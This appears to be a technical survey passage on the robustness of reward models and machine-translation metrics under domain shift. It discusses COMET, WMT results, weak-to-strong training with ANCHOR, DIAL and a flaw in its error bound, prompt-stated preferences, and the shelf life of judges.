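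*One Bias After Another* (2026) divides reward model biases by how easily they can be corrected. A developer can use a linear probe, a simple formula that reads a property from the model's internal activations, to correct preferences based on an answer's length, expressed uncertainty or position. Sycophancy and sensitivity to a particular model's style are hard to correct with such simple methods. The shortcut that mattered most in PRISM is therefore among the harder ones to remove after training.

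When collecting data, developers can prevent a generator's identity from predicting the winner by using one model to write every response, as in COMMUNITY. This narrows coverage, since the reward model is then trained on only one generator's mistakes. Developers who want several generators can still draw both responses in each pair from the same one, as PRISM does after the first turn.

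## Translation quality metrics in an unfamiliar domain

Most of the reward models discussed so far learned from preferences between two responses. Learned metrics for machine translation usually learn from numerical ratings of single translations. These ratings also determine the constant offset in the scores, which Bradley–Terry training leaves free. Translation metrics also become less reliable in subjects that their ratings don't cover, so the problem isn't limited to preference models.

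### How COMET learns from human ratings

*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes COMET, a widely used family of learned metrics. COMET takes a source text, a machine translation and a human reference translation. XLM-RoBERTa-large, a pretrained multilingual language model, turns each into a vector. A small network computes a score from these vectors and combinations of them, and training minimises the squared difference between this score and a human rating. Some versions, such as COMET-QE and COMETKiwi, do not use a reference. These are the closest to a reward model, with the source text as the prompt and the translation as the response.

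The ratings come mainly from WMT, an annual conference on machine translation whose organisers have people rate the output of competing systems. Developers pool these ratings across years, language pairs and translation systems. COMET-22, for example, was trained on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019 and one other collection.

The pool also mixes two rating schemes. In direct assessment, an annotator gives the whole translation a score, typically from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the annotator marks each error and its severity, and a formula computes the score, usually by subtracting 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. A translation with one major and two minor errors would then score −7.

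Developers make annotators' scores comparable by standardising them, which means subtracting each annotator's average and dividing by that annotator's standard deviation. Suppose one annotator averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and another averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20. A 90 from the first and an 80 from the second both become +1. Zouhar and colleagues found that training was very unstable when they used raw MQM scores instead.

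Standardising scores erases a real difference in quality if one annotator happened to receive better translations. It also cannot reconcile two schemes that rank the same translations differently, because it changes only the level and spread of the scores.

Training in stages handles the differences between scoring schemes. COMET trains on direct assessments first and MQM scores second, so MQM sets its final standard of quality. MetricX-25, a newer metric built on Google's Gemma 3 model, also trains in stages. According to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), its second stage mixes MQM scores with direct assessments rescaled to the same range. A label in the input indicates which scheme each example uses, much as FLAMe's instructions state each dataset's rule.

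### The biomedical test

WMT often reuses subjects such as news from one year to the next, so a metric's test data may closely resemble its training data. To test COMET and similar metrics on a less familiar domain, Zouhar and colleagues collected about 25,000 MQM ratings of biomedical translations from 21 systems in 11 language directions. Linguists with medical experience rated the translations, and professional translators wrote new references.

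The biomedical data differ from the WMT data in prompts, responses and annotators, as well as in vocabulary. About 72% of the biomedical segments contain no errors, compared with 45% of the WMT segments, but those with errors are worse, with an average score of −7.6, compared with −4.1 for WMT.

Zouhar and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well each metric agreed with the human ratings. Tau is the share of pairs that the metric and the human ratings rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.3 means the metric ranks 65% of pairs correctly.

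A metric's correlation with true quality depends on how much the translations vary in quality, so its correlations in two domains are not directly comparable. For example, suppose a metric's random errors have a standard deviation of 1 in both domains. Its Pearson correlation is 0.89 if true quality has a standard deviation of 2, but 0.45 if that standard deviation is 0.5, even though the metric is equally precise in both domains.

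Zouhar and colleagues therefore compared each metric with a baseline of three surface-form metrics, BLEU, chrF and TER, to see whether its lead over the baseline shrank in the new domain. Surface-form metrics use fixed rules to compare a translation's words or characters with the reference, so they have no training domain. The table gives averages calculated from the paper's results for individual metrics.

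| Type of metric | Tau, WMT | Tau, biomedical | Lead, WMT | Lead, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface-form | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| Pretrained, not fine-tuned on ratings | 0.184 | 0.245 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
| Prompted language model | 0.251 | 0.166 | 0.109 | −0.002 |
| Fine-tuned on ratings | 0.286 | 0.220 | 0.145 | 0.051 |

The second row covers BERTScore and two versions of Prism. BERTScore compares a pretrained model's representations of the words in the translation and the reference. Prism uses the probability that a translation or paraphrasing model assigns to the text. These metrics increased their lead in the biomedical domain, while the fine-tuned metrics lost about two thirds of theirs. Even so, a version of COMET had the highest biomedical correlation, at 0.284.

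The size of the loss depends heavily on the baseline. The fine-tuned metrics' average lead falls from 0.152 to 0.007 over BLEU alone, but only from 0.146 to 0.120 over TER alone. Reference quality may also matter. Lavie and colleagues later found that surface-form metrics agreed much less with people in language pairs with poor references, while COMET-22's agreement fell far less. The carefully checked biomedical references could therefore have raised the baseline.

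Two metrics that use no reference avoid this problem. COMET-QE's correlation fell from 0.294 on WMT data to 0.205 on biomedical data, while the correlation of Prism's reference-free version rose from 0.121 to 0.267. This suggests that the fine-tuned metrics' weakness is real, though its size is uncertain.

GEMBA, the metric that prompts a GPT model for a score, lost its entire lead. Zouhar and colleagues could not explain this, because OpenAI had not published what the model was trained on.

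### Tracing the loss to fine-tuning

Zouhar and colleagues then retrained COMET with different numbers of passes over the WMT ratings. If fine-tuning gradually distorted useful pretrained representations, biomedical performance should rise early and then collapse. These values of Kendall's tau do not follow that pattern.

| Passes over direct assessments | Passes over MQM scores | WMT | Biomedical |
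|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.324 | 0.282 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.323 | 0.270 |

In another experiment, adding biomedical ratings to the training data raised the biomedical correlation from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000. COMET's design can therefore handle biomedical text if its training data includes biomedical ratings.

The third experiment tested the role of the pretrained model. BERTScore and COMET can both use XLM-RoBERTa, so Zouhar and colleagues trained that model further on biomedical text and rebuilt both metrics on it. BERTScore improved but COMET did not, so COMET's weakness in this domain was evidently not due to how poorly the pretrained model represented biomedical language.

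Zouhar and colleagues attribute the gap to fine-tuning on ratings. The first pass over WMT ratings still roughly quadrupled COMET's correlation on biomedical text, so fine-tuning didn't make it worse there. Fine-tuning taught COMET to judge translations, but some of what it learned was specific to WMT's texts, systems or annotators, and the experiments don't separate these three.

### Why WMT's organisers had found the metrics robust

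In 2022 the organisers of WMT's metrics task reached a different conclusion, calling fine-tuned metrics "not only better, but also robust to different domains," as quoted by Zouhar and colleagues. Their test data covered news, e-commerce, social media and conversation. Biomedical text is further from these domains than they are from one another, with an average vocabulary overlap of 0.44 compared with 0.49 to 0.58.

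The two conclusions also rest on different ideas of robustness. COMET is robust in the biomedical test if that means still beating its rivals in a new domain, but not if it means keeping as large a lead over them. A developer choosing a metric mostly needs the first kind of robustness. The second matters more to someone who has measured a metric's accuracy on WMT data and wants to rely on that figure elsewhere.

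### Newer metrics and prompted models at WMT in 2025

The 2025 WMT task was a harder test because its organisers picked source texts that are difficult to translate, used longer passages, and expanded to 16 language pairs, many of them new. The next table gives results from Lavie and colleagues, in percent, averaged over the 14 language pairs with references. System accuracy measures how well a metric agrees with people about which of two translation systems is better, with partial credit that depends on statistical certainty. Segment accuracy measures agreement with people about different translations of the same passage.

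| Metric | Type | System accuracy | Segment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Surface-form | 78.9 | 55.4 |
| YiSi-1 | Pretrained, not fine-tuned on ratings | 79.1 | 55.8 |
| COMET-22 | Fine-tuned on ratings | 70.9 | 53.9 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | Fine-tuned on ratings | 72.7 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 84.9 | 48.9 |
| TASER, with reference | Prompted reasoning model (o3) | 84.6 | 54.9 |

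The fine-tuned metrics trailed chrF, a formula from 2015, on both measures. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and do not fully explain it. The unfamiliar languages and longer passages could be responsible, but so could the translation systems, since some developers had tuned theirs to score well on metrics such as COMET. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that might have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system accuracy rose to 77.0%, while chrF's barely changed. Most of COMET's deficit at the system level therefore came from this kind of response shift. They did not repeat the analysis for segments.

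Prompted language models were the best at ranking systems, but most were poor at comparing translations of one passage. All 12 general-purpose models that the organisers prompted directly had lower segment accuracy than a control metric that is given only the translation (49.4%). One likely reason is that prompted models give many translations the same round score. Such a tie counts as a mistake when people see a difference, but averaging over many passages restores the fine distinctions between systems. Ranking systems well is therefore weak evidence that a model will work well in best-of-N sampling. TASER did much better on segments than the 12 models, which suggests that reasoning, the reference or both can help. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026.

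Prompted models did better on a kind of failure that had rarely come up with older metrics. Some systems translated English into Serbian in the Latin script when the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric flagged translations that annotators had scored below 10 out of 100, using F1, which combines the share of bad translations caught with the share of flags that are correct. For Serbian, a second human annotator reached 86%, Claude 4 73% and COMET-22 42%, while chrF, the simple formula that beat COMET on average, reached only 17%.

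### WMT in 2026

WMT (2026) expanded the task to 21 language pairs, 11 of them new, and replaced references written from scratch with edited machine translations or synthetic references. It also changed the rating scheme again. Annotators now see three translations side by side, mark the errors in each, and then score each from 0 to 100. A developer who pools these ratings with older ones will have to reconcile another scale.

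The organisers planned to include as baselines xCOMET, a fine-tuned metric that also marks errors, and four general-purpose language models, among them Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the resulting findings paper, whose title describes compact open models as "competitive quality evaluators." Small models that perform competitively on WMT's test could make evaluation cheaper, but COMET's history is a reason to test them separately in each new domain.

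### Adapting a metric to a new domain

Evidence from commercial translation suggests the gap remained in 2026. *LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) tested COMETKiwi and a prompted GEMBA metric on localisation, the translation of material such as product interfaces and technical documentation. Both metrics usually identified the preferred translation in WMT data, but neither did so consistently in localisation data.

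COMETKiwi makes some basic mistakes. Its tokeniser, the program that splits text into pieces, treats ordinary and non-breaking spaces as the same, so the metric cannot detect whether French punctuation is spaced correctly. Extra ratings would not fix this without a change to the tokeniser. COMETKiwi also gave a score of 84.2 to a German translation that filled in a deliberate blank and only 78.9 to one that correctly left it empty.

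Localisation companies rarely have human ratings, but they do have post-edits, which are machine translations that a person has corrected. Hämmerl and colleagues used these to form preference pairs in which the corrected version beats the original. They also gave each original an artificial score based mainly on how closely its characters match the corrected version, then standardised these scores within each client project, as if each project were one annotator.

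The artificial scores train COMETKiwi with the usual squared error. For the pairs, the loss is

max(0, 0.02 − (x_w − x_l)),

where x_w is the score of the corrected version and x_l that of the original. If the corrected version leads by 0.005, the loss is 0.015. Once the lead reaches 0.02 the loss is zero, so training has no reason to widen the gap further, as it would under the Bradley–Terry loss. Hämmerl and colleagues argue that a metric needs both kinds of data, because pairs teach it to compare translations of one source and scores keep its ratings on a stable scale.

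Training on 10,000 scored translations and 5,000 pairs of original and corrected translations made the adapted metric markedly better at telling the two apart. This test somewhat favours the method because it treats every edit as an improvement, even those that reflect an editor's taste. But the metric also improved on a separate set of 3,000 translations that professional translators had rated. Ordinary post-edits contained too few examples of rare mistakes, such as wrong digits in long numbers, so learning to detect these required another 5,000 pairs with deliberately inserted errors.

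*Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems* (Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami, 2026) likewise finds that metrics without references benefit substantially from training on the target domain, and says they are vulnerable because good ratings are scarce. Combining several unadapted metrics is probably a poor substitute for this training, because averaging would not remove the errors they share. Hämmerl and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Schmidt and colleagues, which found that different metrics tend to make the same errors, while human annotators' errors are largely independent.

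## Carrying a reward model to a preference dataset it has not seen

Hämmerl and colleagues could adapt a translation metric because their clients' corrected translations served as labels for the new domain. A developer who moves a reward model to a new kind of conversation often has no labels for it. Two methods for this case work on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Representation anchoring keeps the hidden states close to those of the pretrained model. DIAL makes the hidden states of unlabelled text from the new domain hard to tell apart from those of the labelled text. Both methods raised average accuracy on new data, but neither can detect when the new annotators follow a different rule.

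### How much accuracy a change of dataset costs

Le and colleagues measured how much accuracy reward models lose on preference datasets they have not seen. They used six public datasets, three about helpfulness (Anthropic's helpfulness data, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic's harmlessness data, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on all three in its group. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent for Llama models with 8 billion parameters trained on the datasets' own labels.

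| Training data | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic helpfulness | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 was 18 points less accurate on Anthropic's data than on HelpSteer3. Some of that drop comes from harder test pairs, since even the model trained on Anthropic's data got only 72.6% of them right. The HelpSteer3 model scored 11.7 points lower than that model on the same test. Across all such comparisons, including those with a second model family, the average loss was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness.

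The harmlessness average hides large differences. Llama trained on PKU-SafeRLHF did 9.9 points worse on RAIL than Llama trained on RAIL. But Llama trained on RAIL got 96.5% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs right, compared with 89.3% for Llama trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, even though RAIL is less than a third of the size. The reason is unclear, but a good result in one direction evidently doesn't imply a good result in the other.

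### A weak teacher and a strong student

Le and colleagues were mainly interested in reward models that learn from imperfect labels. As AI systems take on work that people cannot judge reliably, human labels may contain more mistakes. Researchers simulate this by using a small model's labels in place of human ones, a set-up called weak-to-strong generalisation.

The procedure splits a training set in half. A small reward model, the weak teacher, learns from the original labels of one half. It then gives each pair in the other half a probability q that response a beats response b. A larger reward model, the strong student, learns only from these probabilities. If p is the student's own probability for a pair, its loss is

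−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p equals q. The teachers were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and the students were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For comparison, Le and colleagues trained a "ceiling" model of the student's size on the original labels.

Three metrics compare the student with its teacher. Weak-to-strong raw gain (WRG) is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the source dataset, the one they trained on. Absolute out-of-distribution gain (AOG) is the same difference on another dataset. The net transfer score (NTS) subtracts any loss on the source dataset from the gain on the new one:

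NTS = AOG − max(0, −WRG).

The metrics can conflict, as they do for SEAM, an earlier method in which the strong model writes principles for judging a pair and the weak model then picks the label. On HelpSteer3, the Llama teacher trained on that dataset had an accuracy of 74.03% and the SEAM student had 58.36%, so the student's WRG is −15.67. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the teacher had 52.96% and the student 62.91%, so its AOG is 9.95. Its NTS is 9.95 − 15.67 = −5.72. A developer who will use the model only on the new kind of data can ignore the penalty for lower accuracy on HelpSteer3 and look at AOG.

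Gains on the source dataset did not always carry over to other datasets. With ordinary training on Anthropic's harmlessness data, the Llama student beat its teacher by 3.09 points on that dataset but only matched it on RAIL. When the loss included a term favouring confident predictions, the Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF gained 1.23 points there but lost 0.39 on Anthropic's harmlessness data. Conversely, the Qwen student given ordinary training on UltraFeedback fell 0.41 points below its teacher there but beat it by 3.61 on HelpSteer3.

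Earlier studies of weak-to-strong generalisation reported performance gap recovered (PGR), which divides the student's gain over the teacher by the ceiling's gain over the teacher. A student halfway between the two has a PGR of 50%. PGR loses its meaning when the ceiling barely beats the teacher. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the Qwen teacher scored 71.05% accuracy, the ceiling 71.31% and the anchored student 73.80%. Dividing the student's gain of 2.75 points by the gap of 0.26 gives a PGR of 1,058%. The ceiling's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.72 points over three training runs. If it had been one standard deviation lower, the gap would have been −0.46 points and the same student's PGR −598%.

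### Holding hidden states near the pretrained model

Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on one dataset damages features that the pretrained model could have used on others. In their place the model may learn features that work only on the source, such as the shortcuts that Verhoeven and colleagues found. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalises the student for moving away from it. Let h_t be the student's final-layer hidden state for token t of a response, h_t^ref the frozen copy's, n the number of tokens in the response and d the number of entries in each state. The penalty for response y is

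A(y) = (1 / nd) Σ_t ‖h_t − h_t^ref‖²,

and the loss on a pair is the weak-to-strong loss plus λ[A(y_a) + A(y_b)], with λ = 0.0001.

Suppose a response has two tokens and d is 2. If the student's states are (1, 2) and (0, 1) and the frozen copy's are (1, 1) and (2, 1), the squared differences add up to 5. Dividing by the number of tokens times d gives a penalty of 5/4 = 1.25. The penalty excludes the prompt's tokens. In one representative run, the extra pass through the frozen copy lengthened training by about 14%. The finished reward model runs without the copy, so scoring takes no extra compute.

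ANCHOR was best or tied for best among four methods in 41 of 60 comparisons, which cover five values (WRG, and AOG and NTS on two other datasets) for each combination of six training sets and two model families. The accuracies in the paper's table differ slightly from the values used for this count and give only 36. Including NTS also favours ANCHOR, because NTS penalises students that fall below the teacher on the source dataset, and none of ANCHOR's did. On accuracy alone, ANCHOR was best in 11 of the 24 transfers to another dataset, SEAM in seven, ordinary training in four and the confidence-based method in two. ANCHOR beat ordinary training by an average of 1.1 points on the source datasets and 0.9 points on the others.

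Most of the loss from changing datasets remained with ANCHOR. On a new dataset, the ordinary student trailed a strong model trained on that dataset's own labels by 6.37 points on average. A strong model trained on the source dataset's original labels trailed by 5.22 points, so the weak labels accounted for only 1.15 points of the student's gap. ANCHOR cut that 1.15 to 0.23. All the anchored models learned from weak labels, so the experiments do not show whether anchoring would reduce the 5.22-point gap for a model trained on human labels.

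The clearest failure was Qwen's transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the teacher's accuracy was 59.4% and the anchored student's was 56.8%. The strong model got only 58.4% when trained on HelpSteer3's original labels, so weak labels cannot be the whole reason. Changing the anchor's strength or the anchored layer did not help. The strong model was capable of a higher score, since the SEAM student reached 67.6% on the same test, though it did badly on HelpSteer3. The model probably learned a preference from HelpSteer3's labels that Anthropic's annotators did not share. The much longer preferred answers in HelpSteer3 make this explanation plausible but don't prove it.

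Simpler ways of restraining training achieved part of ANCHOR's effect. Le and colleagues tried stopping early, training fewer parameters, and moving the trained weights part of the way back to the pretrained ones. The strongest alternative was L2-SP, which penalises changes in the parameters instead of the hidden states. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, L2-SP had an AOG of 9.0 points on UltraFeedback, compared with 7.9 for ANCHOR, but 4.2 on Anthropic's helpfulness data, compared with 8.2. In the same setting, results improved each time Le and colleagues weakened the anchor, so an anchor weaker than any they tried might do better.

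Anchoring also improved the choice between responses. Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses 48.9% of the time with anchoring and 45.2% without it.

### Earlier evidence from 69 shifts

*Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested that ordinary fine-tuning makes poor use of what a pretrained model represents. It tested LLaMA reward models on 69 combinations of training and test data. Some of these combinations were simply large shifts, and the models often handled them well. For example, after training on Python programming tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model judged answers to US history questions with 84% accuracy.

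Other shifts tested for a particular mistake, and the models did much worse on them. After training on ordinary instructions, the model chose blatantly disobedient answers when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. It also chose accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones. Clymer and colleagues compared its choices with a rule that needs no fine-tuning: pick the response that is more predictable under the pretrained model. Across all test sets, the reward model's choices matched this rule on 70% of pairs and the correct labels on 66%. Larger models did better on the large shifts but not, on average, on the shifts that tested for a particular mistake.

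Clymer and colleagues defined differential elicitation as (S − Z) / T to measure what training added. S is the reward model's accuracy on the new data, Z is the accuracy of the predictability rule, and T is the best accuracy the same base model reaches after training on the new kind of data. If S = 60%, Z = 55% and T = 95%, differential elicitation is 5/95, or about 5%. Unlike PGR, this measure divides by an accuracy rather than a difference between two accuracies, so a small denominator cannot inflate it.

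On the 15 hardest shifts, fine-tuning with LoRA gave 94% accuracy when the training and test data came from the same distribution. When the distributions differed, its differential elicitation was 4%, out of a possible 48%. Mass Mean Shift leaves the pretrained model's parameters unchanged. It finds the direction from the average hidden state of bad responses to that of good ones, and scores new responses along it. Its differential elicitation on the shifts was 12%, although its in-distribution accuracy was only 86%. This fits the idea behind anchoring, but Mass Mean Shift was still at or below chance on six of the 15 shifts, so the direction it found often had little to do with following instructions.

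### Making source and target texts look alike

ANCHOR uses no data from the new domain. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, assume the developer has unlabelled prompts and responses from it. Their method, DIAL, follows an older approach based on learning domain-invariant representations. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) defines a representation as domain-invariant if it has the same distribution in the source and target domains. The usual training objective adds the error on the labelled source data to a weighted distance between the two distributions.

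DIAL replaces the last layer of the language model Gemma-2b with two heads. The reward head scores each response. The critic head also outputs one number per response, which DIAL uses during training to estimate the Wasserstein distance between the source and target embeddings. For example, if the source embeddings lie at 0 and 1 on a line and the target embeddings at 3 and 4, each point has to move by 3 to make the two distributions equal, so the distance is 3. Lee and colleagues used the same measure for solution lengths.

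There is another way to calculate the same distance, and it explains the critic. Take every function f whose output never changes faster than its input, and find the largest possible value of

(average of f over the source) − (average of f over the target).

In the example, f(z) = −z gives −0.5 − (−3.5) = 3. The critic is a small network that learns this function. A gradient penalty keeps its slope close to 1, because a steeper function could make the difference arbitrarily large.

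Each round of training has three parts:

1. With the language model frozen, update the critic to increase the difference between its average outputs on source and target texts.
2. With the critic frozen, update the language model to reduce that difference.
3. Update the language model and the reward head on the labelled source pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

If training succeeds, the critic can no longer separate source embeddings from target embeddings. Ideally, good target responses then lie near good source responses, so the reward head ranks both correctly.

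### Four transfers

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on four kinds of transfer. The table compares it with training on source labels alone and with training on target labels, which DIAL does not use. The first three rows give average accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between the reward model's scores and human scores.

| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
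|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Formal to informal posts | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled examples to a full dataset | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Short arguments to whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

In the first three transfers, what counts as a good response stays the same. For the language transfer, Wu and Choudhury machine-translated Reddit questions and answers and kept the original readers' preferences. For the second transfer, the source data were Reddit posts that a language model had rewritten in formal English, and the target data were the original posts. The ten labelled examples came from the same safety dataset as the target.

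Only the essay transfer changes what the labels measure. The source scores are for fragments of an argument, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, and the target scores are for complete student essays. On this transfer, DIAL closed about 14% of the gap between source and target labels. A simpler baseline, which also trains the model to generate the preferred source responses, did about as well (0.56). The essays are also much longer than the fragments, so the change in labels may not be the only reason this transfer is hard.

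DIAL can also adapt a reward model while reinforcement learning changes the policy. Wu and Choudhury repeated the alignment after every training epoch, using the policy's newest responses as the target text. On a small set of borderline safety prompts, the policy improved faster than it did with a fixed reward model.

### A gap in the error bound

Wu and Choudhury also offer a theorem in support of DIAL. They define a reward model's error as the average of

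σ(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w)),

where an underlying true reward decides which response is the winner y_w and which the loser y_l. They assume that r is K-Lipschitz, meaning that its score changes by at most K for each unit of distance between two inputs. The theorem then states that

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target distributions of prompts and responses. DIAL's training reduces both terms on the right, which would explain why it works.

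The theorem is false without a further assumption. In one counterexample, the responses to a prompt are points on a line. The source pair is at 0 and 1, with the higher true reward at 1. The target pair is at 0.01 and 1.01, with the higher true reward at 0.01. The reward model r(z) = 10z has K = 10. Its source error is σ(−10), which is almost zero, and its target error is σ(10), which is almost one. W is 0.01, so the theorem would limit the target error to about 0.05.

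The proof fails where it replaces the loser and the winner with y and y′, two responses in no stated order. After that, the calculation no longer depends on the true reward. If the two responses are equally likely to come in either order, the average of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) is ½ for every reward model, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. Another step averages over y′ within each domain and then treats the two results as the same function, which is correct only if y′ has the same distribution in both domains.

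The reward model must therefore be smooth, and similar pairs in the two domains must also have similar winners under the true preferences. One could repair the theorem by measuring W between distributions of pairs labelled with their winner and loser, but this requires target labels, which DIAL's intended users don't have.

### Why aligned representations can fail

Older theory includes the missing term. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove for classifiers that

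target error ≤ source error + distance between the inputs + difference between the labelling rules.

The last term is the average difference between the source and target labels for the same input. It is close to zero for translated Reddit posts. Under preference shift it can be large, and it cannot be estimated from unlabelled text. A second version of the theorem replaces this term with the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that when no classifier does well on both, training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the target.

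Aligning the representations can even create a conflict between labels where there was none. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single input number x. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are labeled 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are labeled 1 below 1½. Before alignment, the rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is right on every input in both domains.

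Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so they are perfectly aligned. But the upper half has label 1 in the source, while the lower half has label 1 in the target. Any classifier that uses only the shifted input is therefore wrong in exactly one domain at every point. Its two error rates add up to 1, so if training brings the source error down to zero, every target prediction is wrong.

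The same can happen to preferences if, for example, source annotators want detailed answers to technical questions and target annotators want brief answers to casual ones. Alignment removes the differences between source and target texts, including the features a reward model would need to decide whether to favor detail or brevity. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a similar problem in a toy task where the model has to find the odd item in a list of foods. If each source list contains fruits and one vegetable, and each target list contains vegetables and one fruit, the model can align the two and still learn the wrong rule of picking the item that isn't a fruit.

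DIAL helped in less adversarial versions of this task. Wu and Choudhury trained on lists with one main category of food, such as desserts, and tested on lists with another. Across 20 such transfers, average accuracy rose from 32% with source labels alone to 56% with DIAL (guessing gives 20%).

Zhao and colleagues also prove that perfect alignment forces errors when the labels have different frequencies in the two domains. Suppose a verifier marks solutions right or wrong, and 30% of source solutions and 70% of target solutions are right. With aligned representations, the verifier marks the same share of solutions as right in both domains, so its error rates in the two domains must add up to at least 40%. If it marks 30% as right, for example, it is wrong on at least 40% of the target solutions. Their general formula gives a weaker minimum of about 6% for this sum, but it also covers partial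 alignment. The formula sets no minimum for preference pairs in random order, because the first response wins half the time in every dataset. For such pairs, the danger comes from conflicting rules, as in the example with the shifted numbers.

In experiments on recognising handwritten digits and house numbers, Zhao and colleagues saw target accuracy rise quickly during alignment and then slowly fall, while source accuracy kept improving. A developer without target labels would not know when to stop training. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, a follow-up by Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues, proposes a different assumption for domains whose label frequencies differ. It requires the representations to match within each label, which nobody can confirm without target labels.

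### Preferences stated in the prompt

A reward model can follow an unfamiliar preference without new training if the prompt states that preference. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested how well 24 reward models do this. For each of 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four prompts, each making a different response the most suitable. In a task about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

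Every response is the right choice for one of the four prompts. A reward model that ignores the prompt and relies on length, generator style or any other feature of the response alone therefore gets exactly 50% of pairs right and picks the best of four responses 25% of the time. The table gives results in percent. The last column is the share of cases in which a model ranked all four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt.

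| Model | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, ranking all four at once | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, scoring one at a time | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |

No model did better on pairs than the 8-billion-parameter scalar model in the first row. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which had scored 96.4% on RewardBench, got 68.0% of the pairs right here. The largest Qwen judge matched the best scalar model's accuracy, but its rankings were far less stable when the wording of the prompt changed. The stability measure is strict, since it counts swapping two unsuitable responses as a change even if the first choice stays the same.

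Reasoning tasks were especially hard for the models. The best scalar model picked the right response out of four in 42% of reasoning tasks, compared with 56% in chat. Zhou and Li had checked that the mathematics and code answers were correct, so the responses differed only in style. They suggest that stylistic differences are harder to detect in a derivation or a program because there is less room for them.

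Language models wrote all the responses and tailored prompts and did most of the quality control, while people checked a random fifth of the tasks. It is hard to say how far above 70% a perfect reward model could score, because there is no score for human readers. The results are still relevant to a simple remedy for preference shift, which is to write the new annotators' guidelines into the prompt, as Vu and colleagues did when they trained FLAMe. A reward model without such training would probably apply the guidelines unreliably.

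## Judges trained on older models and tested on newer ones

Developers keep releasing new language models, so a judge has to assess unfamiliar responses even when the questions and the standard for a good answer stay the same. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu et al., 2025) found that judges were less accurate on responses from newer models, and that retraining on such responses helped. But much of the drop seems to come from harder test pairs rather than outdated training.

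### Weak and strong generators

Singh and colleagues treat a judge's input as a question from one distribution and two responses from another, so they can change one and hold the other fixed. Their two datasets, DeepScaleR and MMLU-Pro, both have answer keys, so the standard for judging responses stays the same. DeepScaleR contains 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro is the multiple-choice test that Lee and colleagues used for their verifiers.

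Nine openly available models answered each question 20 times. The four weak models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, represent older models. The five strong ones, such as Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, represent newer models, although this group also includes much larger models. On DeepScaleR, the weak models were right on 17% to 26% of attempts and the strong ones on 42% to 50%. On MMLU-Pro, the ranges were 34% to 43% for the weak models and 56% to 69% for the strong ones.

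Each pair consists of a right and a wrong response by the same generator, so a judge cannot pick the right one by recognizing which generator wrote it. A question yields a pair only if the generator got it right at least once and wrong at least once in 20 attempts. This removes many hard questions from the weak generators' data and many easy ones from the strong generators' data, so Singh and colleagues kept only questions that appeared in both.

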